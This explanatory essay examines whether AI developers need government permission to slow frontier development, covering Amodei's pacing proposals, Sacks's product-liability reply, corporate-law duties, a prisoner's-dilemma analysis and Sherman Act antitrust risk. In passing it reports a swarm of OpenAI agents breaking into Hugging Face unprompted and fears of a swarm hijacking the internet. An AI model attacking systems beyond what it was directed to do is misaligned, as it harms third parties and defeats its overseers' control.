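# Whether AI Developers Need Government Permission to Slow Down, and Whether Product Liability Could Take Its Place

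## The dispute of September 2026 and what each side asked for

Only a few companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, train frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. During 2026, people at these companies began to argue publicly that the models were improving too fast for safety work to keep up. They proposed "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the rate at which models become more capable without stopping development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the United States government for tools to slow AI if needed, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

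In September the heads of the companies joined in, and the argument became a legal one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown and said that part of it would need government support. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, answered that the companies were free to slow down and should stop asking for things in return. He said they needed neither relief from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, nor an official approval process for their models, because product liability already constrained them. Product liability is the part of tort law that requires makers and sellers to pay for the harm their defective products cause. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages. Most of the relevant law is American. The European Union is the main comparison because, from 9 December 2026, its rules treat standalone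 software as a product under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

### Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked for AI models to improve more slowly and said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. Companies would keep building stronger models but take enough time with each one to align it (roughly, to make it pursue what its developers intend) and add safeguards. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

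Two things had convinced Amodei. The first was that AI had, he wrote, been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to attack it. Amodei granted that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

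When an open letter proposed a pause in 2023, he did not see the point of slowing down, because he thought researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of the day. He thinks they can learn from current models both how to build AI well and what goes wrong when it is built badly. He now believes that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

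His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as an example, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks.
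2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries settle on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed immediately and unilaterally to having evaluators inside the company, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its rivals. This commitment is narrower than a promise to slow down, because evaluators only let outsiders check whether a company is keeping such a promise. The limits on speed would come from coordination between companies, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

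Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied the same day in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators on the same terms. Musk replied "Dario is right", which Grech (2026) used as a title. Neither man promised to slow down, though some commentators read the two replies as agreement to join a slowdown.

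President Trump was hostile to the slowdown. He told journalists at his Irish golf resort that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he called the premise of the slowdown a "sick conspiracy". According to Grech, three days later neither Altman nor Musk had said anything more in its defence.

### Sacks's reply

Sacks had been the White House AI and crypto czar until March. By September he was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the president and cannot license or penalise anyone. His views therefore indicated where the administration leaned, but were not an agency decision.

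Sacks replied on social media, and Constantin (2026) went through the post on 13 September in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is "for you to agree not to build it". He said they should stop pretending that the government has to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He then wrote, as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

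He also attacked the evaluators, writing that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, they would show they wanted regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Both remarks appear in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson. Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the column, according to its closing note.

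Sacks's advice to "agree" not to build could raise an antitrust problem. Anthropic can decide by itself to hold back, but if it agrees with OpenAI that both will do so, that is an arrangement between competitors, which antitrust law examines and Sacks himself called a cartel. He may have meant only that each company should decide for itself, as his interviews two days after Amodei's essay suggest.

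In one of them, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he put the responsibility for safety on developers and suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said. The other was with Bloomberg, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 described it in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). Sacks said that Anthropic and OpenAI should make their own products safe and slow down by themselves if necessary, but he opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that safety was a basic obligation that the companies should not trade for exemptions from antitrust law or liability, and it felt to him as if they were bargaining.

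He did accept some regulation. He told Bloomberg that the United States should have certain standards for transparency and auditing, which he called a good idea provided that the auditors were truly independent of every AI company. This brings his position closer to that of Amodei, who wanted Congress to require transparency and third-party audits. They disagree about who could serve as an auditor, most obviously about METR.

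Sacks also got unlikely support from Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. She posted on 13 September that large AI companies bear product liability for their models and could face civil and even criminal proceedings if they released unsafe technology. Sacks told Bloomberg that he agreed. People who were not allies of the administration also appealed to existing law. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked in the left-leaning *American Prospect* why anyone should panic when existing laws were available. Their article, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, also raised the suspicion that the companies' finances were behind the talk of slowing down. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo did not side with Sacks but thought liability was a key issue. He argued that big technology companies had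 grown for 25 years by leaving others to bear costs the companies had caused.

### Permission to slow down or permission to coordinate

Part of Sacks's reply assumed that the companies had asked for permission to slow down, but Amodei had not. In Amodei's view, Anthropic could use the evaluators immediately without anyone's consent, while certain forms of coordination between companies needed government support.

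How much help he wanted with coordination is less clear. Later in the essay, in a passage quoted by The Patriot Post, he wrote, fairly modestly, that "for antitrust reasons" it would help for the government "to mediate or at least enable these discussions". Reporters described a stronger request. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, wrote that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver, which is a government assurance that it will not treat a stated kind of cooperation as unlawful collusion. 凤凰网 described the request as an exemption for safety talks. A waiver for safety talks would cover much less than a waiver for an agreement on how fast each company may improve its models.

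The requests later grew to include a broad antitrust exemption that would let AI companies coordinate a slowdown. The companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about it by October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that sought more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

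Sacks's complaint about an "approval process" has a firmer basis, though probably in a text earlier than the September essay. None of the essay's three steps requires a company to get government approval before it trains or releases a model. In June, however, Amodei had published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Axios summarized his position in the headline *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). To block dangerous models, a government would need some procedure for deciding which ones to block.

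The words "supersedes product liability" are harder to trace to Amodei. The Patriot Post said the September essay did not mention product liability and criticized him for the omission. Congress could create an approval process and leave tort claims as they are, or it could write a statute that overrides those claims, which lawyers call pre-emption. Sacks objected to an approval process combined with pre-emption, and his objections do not necessarily apply to approval alone.

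### Four separate questions

Nobody in the dispute said that a company was forbidden to slow down alone. Amodei's concern was commercial. He warned of a "race to the bottom" and argued that a coordinated strategy would give developers time while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. David Karpf, a critic of the industry, questioned how much this concern affected Amodei's actions. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public, and remarked in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

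**May rivals agree to slow down together?** Amodei saw the law as an obstacle to such an agreement, while Sacks thought this was a pretext. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The risk of being sued was real, whatever the merits of the claim. Within days, four consumers filed a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google had agreed to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

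**Should government be able to stop a company that will not slow down?** A voluntary pact does not bind a developer that refuses to join. Karpf argued that supervisors in banks have an effect only because serious government penalties back them, and that the evaluators in Amodei's version had no such backing. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) called one of them a speed limit. Sacks objects that such powers would protect the companies already in front. One reason they might, according to the Patriot Post, is that an audit costs about the same whatever a company's size, so a large developer can absorb the cost but a start-up may not be able to.

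Sacks's position depends on liability making developers slow down. Someone could agree with him and Khan that developers should pay for the harm they cause, yet doubt that the prospect of paying would slow them down. The doubt is partly about which of a developer's activities a lawsuit can cover, and partly about when it can be brought.

### Training, internal use and release

A model acquires its abilities in training, when the developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts it step by step. The developer can then use the model inside the company, to write code or help build the next model. Release means making it available outside the company, as a chatbot, a paid service for other companies' software, or a file that anyone can download. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Recursive self-improvement needs only training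 and internal use, so a rule that begins at release would not address the first of Amodei's two worries. Product liability applies most clearly at release, when a product passes to buyers and users. If a model injures a stranger while still running inside the company, the stranger might sue for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care towards someone to whom care is owed. But that claim would be about the company's conduct, and the company could answer that it had not yet sold anybody a product.

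### Rules before harm and rules after it

An approval process operates before anyone is hurt. Officials must consent, or have a chance to object, before a developer trains or releases a model, so they have to judge a danger that has not yet appeared. They can err by delaying useful models or by approving a dangerous one. Disclosure and audit duties also apply beforehand but leave the decision with the company, and Sacks was willing to go no further than these. Liability mostly operates after the harm, when an injured person sues and has to prove a case, and a court decides who pays. The criminal proceedings that Khan mentioned would usually come afterwards too. A lawsuit can influence a developer in advance only if managers foresee a claim, estimate what it would cost them, and spend money or time to avoid it. That estimate stops growing once the damages exceed everything the company could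 pay, which is a serious limit if the harm reaches the hundreds of billions of dollars that Amodei described.

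## Slowing down alone: legal freedom and commercial cost

Sacks was right that an AI company needs nobody's permission to slow down. No general rule of American law obliges a developer to train a model or to release one it has trained. Anthropic made its own choice to withhold a model from the public in the spring of 2026. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no regulator or government could have required the company to hold the model back. Developers owe duties to shareholders, investors and customers, and some of these can make a delay expensive, but it is hard to find one that forbids it.

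### Duties to shareholders, investors and customers

Company directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and shareholders who think a delay has wasted their money can sue the directors for breaching them. But under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors with no personal stake in a decision made it on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. The judge does not ask whether the decision was wise. Protecting a model from theft, avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers' trust are all obvious business reasons to postpone a training run.

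Corporate law does limit a board's freedom to slow down. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court held that directors of an ordinary for-profit corporation cannot pursue a policy that openly rejects making money for its shareholders. The court struck down a measure that the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified-ads site, had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, and had defended as a way to protect the site's culture of public service. The board of Google's parent company or of Meta might therefore be in legal trouble if it ended frontier work for good and declared that shareholders did not matter. A board that delayed a model by six weeks, or even a year, and justified the delay as serving the company's long-term value would probably be safe.

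Directors may run a greater legal risk by ignoring a danger than by slowing down. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety.

Anthropic's directors have still more freedom to slow down. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before first selling shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A shareholder can sue over how they strike that balance, but under the Delaware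 statute an informed and disinterested decision stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The statute gives the general public no right to sue, so this legal form allows restraint but does not require it.

Outside shareholders could not easily vote to make Anthropic move faster either. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors can still value the shares lower, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) considered this possible because of Anthropic's legal form.

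OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. As a condition of the restructuring, Delaware's attorney general required the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. On paper, this gives OpenAI's directors less excuse than Anthropic's to cite shareholders as a reason to hurry.

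A stock listing adds disclosure duties. The Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for important falsehoods and omissions in its registration statement, and anti-fraud rules cover what it tells investors afterwards. A company remains free to change its training schedule, but it could face liability if it hid a delay after telling investors to expect the model sooner. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, after a share sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later, so a buyer might ask whether the company had already decided on it when it sold the shares. But a shareholder who sues generally needs to have lost money, and the price rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic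 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

Contracts can create something closer to an obligation to release. A developer that has promised a customer a particular model by a particular date breaches the contract if it misses the date, and would usually owe money. It can avoid this by promising only models that already exist. Contracts with suppliers may matter more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the listing. If a contract requires the company to pay for capacity even when it doesn't use it, a delay leaves it paying for idle chips unless it can switch them to serving customers or running smaller experiments. Anthropic can afford that for six weeks, but a halt long enough to stop its revenue growing could leave it unable to pay.

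The federal government has powers over a developer that other customers lack. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not permit every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic also warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. The dispute was about how the government could use the models, not how fast Anthropic built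 them, but a developer that withheld a model from the government might face similar treatment.

The closest thing to a power to compel is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically. It lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. The rules that implement it allow a company to refuse an order for something it does not supply. This exception seems to cover a model that nobody has trained, though perhaps not a finished one that the company already sells.

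### Delays and restricted releases in 2026

The model Anthropic withheld in the spring was Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, it could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers have not yet discovered or patched. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a handful of critical infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to help them repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Reports soon emerged, as Just Security noted, that unauthorized users had got into Mythos anyway. The restriction also applied only to release, and Anthropic, which had already trained the model, could go on using it internally.

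OpenAI went further in August by slowing the training of its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety policy. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

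ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that Altman said at the time that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". He still expected a new model soon and thought the pause would affect later releases, according to 刘 (2026), in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. The same article reported OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. It also reported that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had grown by 18% to $6.7 billion, which disappointed some investors, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. OpenAI released Astra soon afterwards, so the pause did not keep it out of the market for long.

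Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced in the second of his essays on pacing that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, which a thief would need to copy it. Smaller-scale research continued. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make models more capable. Nolan reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

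The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave a median of only 2 to 3 days, from a wide distribution, and thought this slightly too low. The figure comes from the group's own computer model of AI progress, which the forecasters use to estimate how much later certain milestones arrive under a given policy. The delay has so little effect because Anthropic is holding back one training run but not the research around it. Its staff can keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the run can presumably use them when it starts.

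The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model if the company keeps it up throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. It then delays the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4. Amodei wants legislation to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland projected that this would delay the automation of research by about 2 months and that of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in an AI model. These figures depend heavily on the group's assumptions about how AI research speeds up, which nobody has been able to check against events. The ranking is easier to believe than the exact numbers, because a wait that recurs with every AI model and restricts the use of AI to build AI should matter more than one late start.

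Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another thought the transfer of researchers was a real sacrifice. If Lifland's estimate is about right, Amodei has probably overstated the sacrifice. A delay that sets the company's progress back by a few days cannot shorten its lead by six weeks, although the company may still lose some sales if the finished model comes out later.

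Some Anthropic researchers had voiced deeper doubts before the delay. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jacob Coxon left the company rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that would be difficult or impossible to control. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan.

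### Why each company goes fast

Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown that a developer can slow down alone for some weeks. The argument that slowing down alone fails is about longer and costlier delays, and a simple game makes it precise. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose once between slowing down and going fast, without knowing the other's choice. The illustrative numbers below measure how well each company does, in arbitrary units.

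| | B slows | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 12, B gets 12 | A gets 3, B gets 14 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 14, B gets 3 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

If B slows, A gets 12 by slowing and 14 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 3 by slowing and 8 by going fast. Going fast is therefore better for A whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 8 each, although each would have got 12 if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it means each company can want a general slowdown and still refuse to begin one.

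Mowshowitz found much the same position in Anthropic's prospectus. On his reading, the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would carry out the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry did. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. Axios described a similar mood at OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

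The game leaves out a lot, though. Nobody in it ever slows alone, yet OpenAI did so in August and Anthropic in November. One likely reason is that a company four months ahead can lose six weeks and still be ahead, so slowing alone hurts it much less than the table's payoffs imply. Suppose that A is such a leader and that slowing alone brings it 9 instead of 3. A now does better by slowing even if B goes fast, because 9 is more than the 8 it would get by going fast too. B's payoffs have not changed, so B goes fast and A slows alone. This works only while the delay is shorter than the lead. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a leader can slow down for weeks and stay ahead, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei would like to spend on alignment.

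Anthropic's lead is not secure either. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz called this growth disappointing and thought the company's models had done poorly for a time against OpenAI's.

The table also assumes that the companies choose only once, but they choose again with every model, and each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose each company slows down until the other goes fast, and then goes fast in every later round. Let *d* be the value a company puts today on one unit in the next round. A company that keeps slowing gets 12 in every round, worth 12/(1 − *d*) in total. A company that goes fast gets 14 once and 8 in every later round, worth 14 + 8*d*/(1 − *d*). Slowing is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more, which is not a demanding condition for a company that expects to be in business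 for years.

Mutual restraint requires each company to see reasonably soon whether the other has slowed, which is one use for embedded evaluators. Each company must also be able to retaliate later if the other stops cooperating. If a company that resumed full speed could reach recursive self-improvement and gain a permanent lead, its rival could not punish it afterwards, so the threat of retaliation would not deter it. Mutual restraint can also start to look like an agreement between competitors, which raises antitrust questions.

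Amodei calls his answer to the dilemma the "race to the top". A company that behaves responsibly attracts staff and customers, and its rivals copy it to avoid losing them. Amodei said that when candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

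In the table, this amounts to a bonus for any company that slows. With a bonus between 2 and 5, slowing is worthwhile only if the other company slows too, so both may still go fast if each expects the other to. With a bonus above 5, each slows whatever the other does. The prospect of paying damages could have a similar effect by making speed less profitable.

The rise in Anthropic's share price suggests that investors did not punish the delay, but it is weak evidence that they rewarded it, since the same essay contained much else and other news may have moved the price. Recruitment also seems better suited to spreading practices that rivals lose little by copying, such as a safety test. A rival that copies a slowdown gives up the advantage it gained when the first company slowed down. Mowshowitz added that a company trying to lead the race to the top also has to stay near the front of the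 race to superintelligence, and so pushes others to go faster. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He also concedes that his method works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, which weakens the case for staying in the lead.

A company might refuse to slow down even if it does not care about money, because it trusts itself with powerful AI more than it trusts its rivals. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post gave an example with invented odds. Suppose a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If it stops and the rival does not, it has made a good outcome less likely by its own estimate. The problem is that its rivals may be just as confident in themselves.

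### Chinese competitors and open-weight models

Even if the American companies all slowed together, developers elsewhere might not. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause," and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. A third company that always goes fast can represent these developers in the game. The 12 units that A and B each get from slowing together then shrink as the delay reduces their lead over the third company.

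The objection gets stronger as the delay gets longer. Amodei said American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up at most an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and less if research continues. Bessent's point is therefore a weak argument against what Anthropic did in November but a strong one against a unilateral pause of several years. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years and concludes that it needs a deal with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

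Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Some precautions, such as securing a model's weights, protect that lead. A thief who copies the weights gets in a day what took the developer months, so six weeks spent securing them could leave Anthropic further ahead of its Chinese competitors than six weeks of extra training.

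A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards, but nobody can take back the copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Just Security stressed this with the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek. If Anthropic withholds a model that is good at breaking into computers, it protects the public only until someone publishes the weights of a model with similar skills. The delay is still worthwhile if defenders use it, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. But once the open model arrives, customers who want the withheld abilities can switch to it, and the cautious developer loses their business without having kept the abilities from spreading.

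### Whether to trust a company that restrains itself

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, rejects the predictions of doom but believes that Amodei means what he says. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) nevertheless argued that a slowdown would suit the leading developers commercially. Their models have improved so fast that gaps, which he calls overhangs, have opened elsewhere in their business, and slower improvement would reduce them. The first he discusses is the capability overhang, a term that usually means abilities that models already have but that products and users do not yet exploit.

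Thompson earlier expected the profits to go to developers that combine a model with their own "harness", the software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks. He has since become less sure. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him that Microsoft has its own harness, in which it can switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. A developer whose customers can replace its model that easily would benefit from time to build products they would be reluctant to give up.

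Thompson's argument fits the game rather well. It helps explain why each company might do better when both slow down than when both go fast, even leaving safety aside. But it gives neither company much reason to slow down alone, because a rival that kept going could win customers with a better model. The argument therefore lends some support to Sacks's suspicion of a coordinated slowdown, but it does not show that a company could slow down alone at little cost.

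Karpf also accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks this matters little because commercial incentives will distort good intentions in predictable ways. He wrote in September that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and are "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way". The company has since delayed its pretraining and moved staff away from building models. Those steps count against the claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic, although the company took them only after completing its share sale.

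The history of Anthropic's safety policy supports his point about revision. In the first version, from September 2023, the company, then worth around $4 billion, promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which are goals that the company publishes and grades itself on.

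Breaking a public commitment does have consequences. Another commenter on LessWrong expected an employee to blow the whistle if Anthropic used the announced delay as cover for racing ahead, and the company would lose some of the trust on which the race to the top depends. But if Anthropic changed its policy openly, a whistleblower would have nothing to expose. It can extend the delay beyond January, as it has said it might, or drop the 14-day wait if the experiment proves too expensive.

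## Slowing down together and antitrust law

As in the two-company game, a delay of more than a few weeks makes commercial sense for a leading developer only if its rivals slow down too. The simplest way to arrange that is for the companies to promise each other to slow down. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from making such promises, so this is where the developers have the strongest case for requesting government permission.

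### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this wording would cover almost any business contract, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

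Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements between competitors without asking what effect they had or why the companies made them. The rule covers price fixing, dividing up customers or territories, and "naked" limits on output, meaning limits that are not needed for a larger joint project. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement harms competition, and the defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit, or that the harm outweighs the benefit.

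A slowdown may not limit output, because a developer that delays its next model can keep selling the current one to everyone who wants it. But companies also compete on quality and innovation, and antitrust enforcers have challenged agreements to limit competition on both. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers over an alleged agreement to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike those carmakers, who were accused of keeping a safer technology off the market, AI developers would be holding back one they consider dangerous.

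Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to kinds of arrangements they have little experience with. Developers would certainly make that argument, but Felstead still sees a considerable risk that a court would treat a contract to pause development as a plain limit on output.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can both bring civil cases, and the department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes. State attorneys general can also sue, as can private companies and consumers, who bring most antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win recover three times their losses, plus legal fees. Suppose an agreed slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $20 each. Their $200 million loss would become a $600 million award, and they could collect all of it from one defendant,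 which would have no right under federal antitrust law to make the others contribute.

### Parallel decisions and public statements

The Supreme Court has described an agreement as a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Rivals can form one without signing anything or even meeting, and a plaintiff can prove one with circumstantial evidence. Without such a commitment, rivals may lawfully do the same thing at the same time, even if each is watching the others and expects them to follow.

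The leading case is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. They pointed out that none of the companies had tried to compete in a neighboring territory, and quoted a chief executive who had said publicly that doing so might make quick money but would not be right. The Court dismissed the case before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents. Each company had its own good reasons not to expand, so the complaint did not plausibly suggest an agreement.

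OpenAI's pause in August fits this pattern well, because the company acted before Amodei's essay and gave reasons from its own safety policy. Anthropic also seems to have decided on its six-week delay on its own. Even slowing down for as long as a rival does is lawful if a company only watches the rival and responds.

Announcing that strategy is riskier. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose certain restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Court allowed the trial judge to infer an agreement among them, since each knew that the plan depended on the others and took part. An essay that asks all the leading developers to slow down, followed by public replies of support, somewhat resembles this case. The resemblance would be much closer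 if the companies then slowed down in ways that made no commercial sense for any of them acting alone.

A company can face antitrust action for proposing collusion even if no rival accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its only rival to collude. On a call with investors, its chief executive had explained the terms on which the company would end a price war. Valassis settled the case, which the commission had brought under its own statute against unfair methods of competition. Private plaintiffs cannot use that statute. Under this precedent, a chief executive runs little risk by telling the public that pacing is necessary, but considerably more by saying that the company will delay its next model by three months if two named rivals do the same.

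Felstead finds a similar distinction in one sentence of OpenAI's charter, the company's statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and that consent would create an agreement.

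### Public safety as a defence

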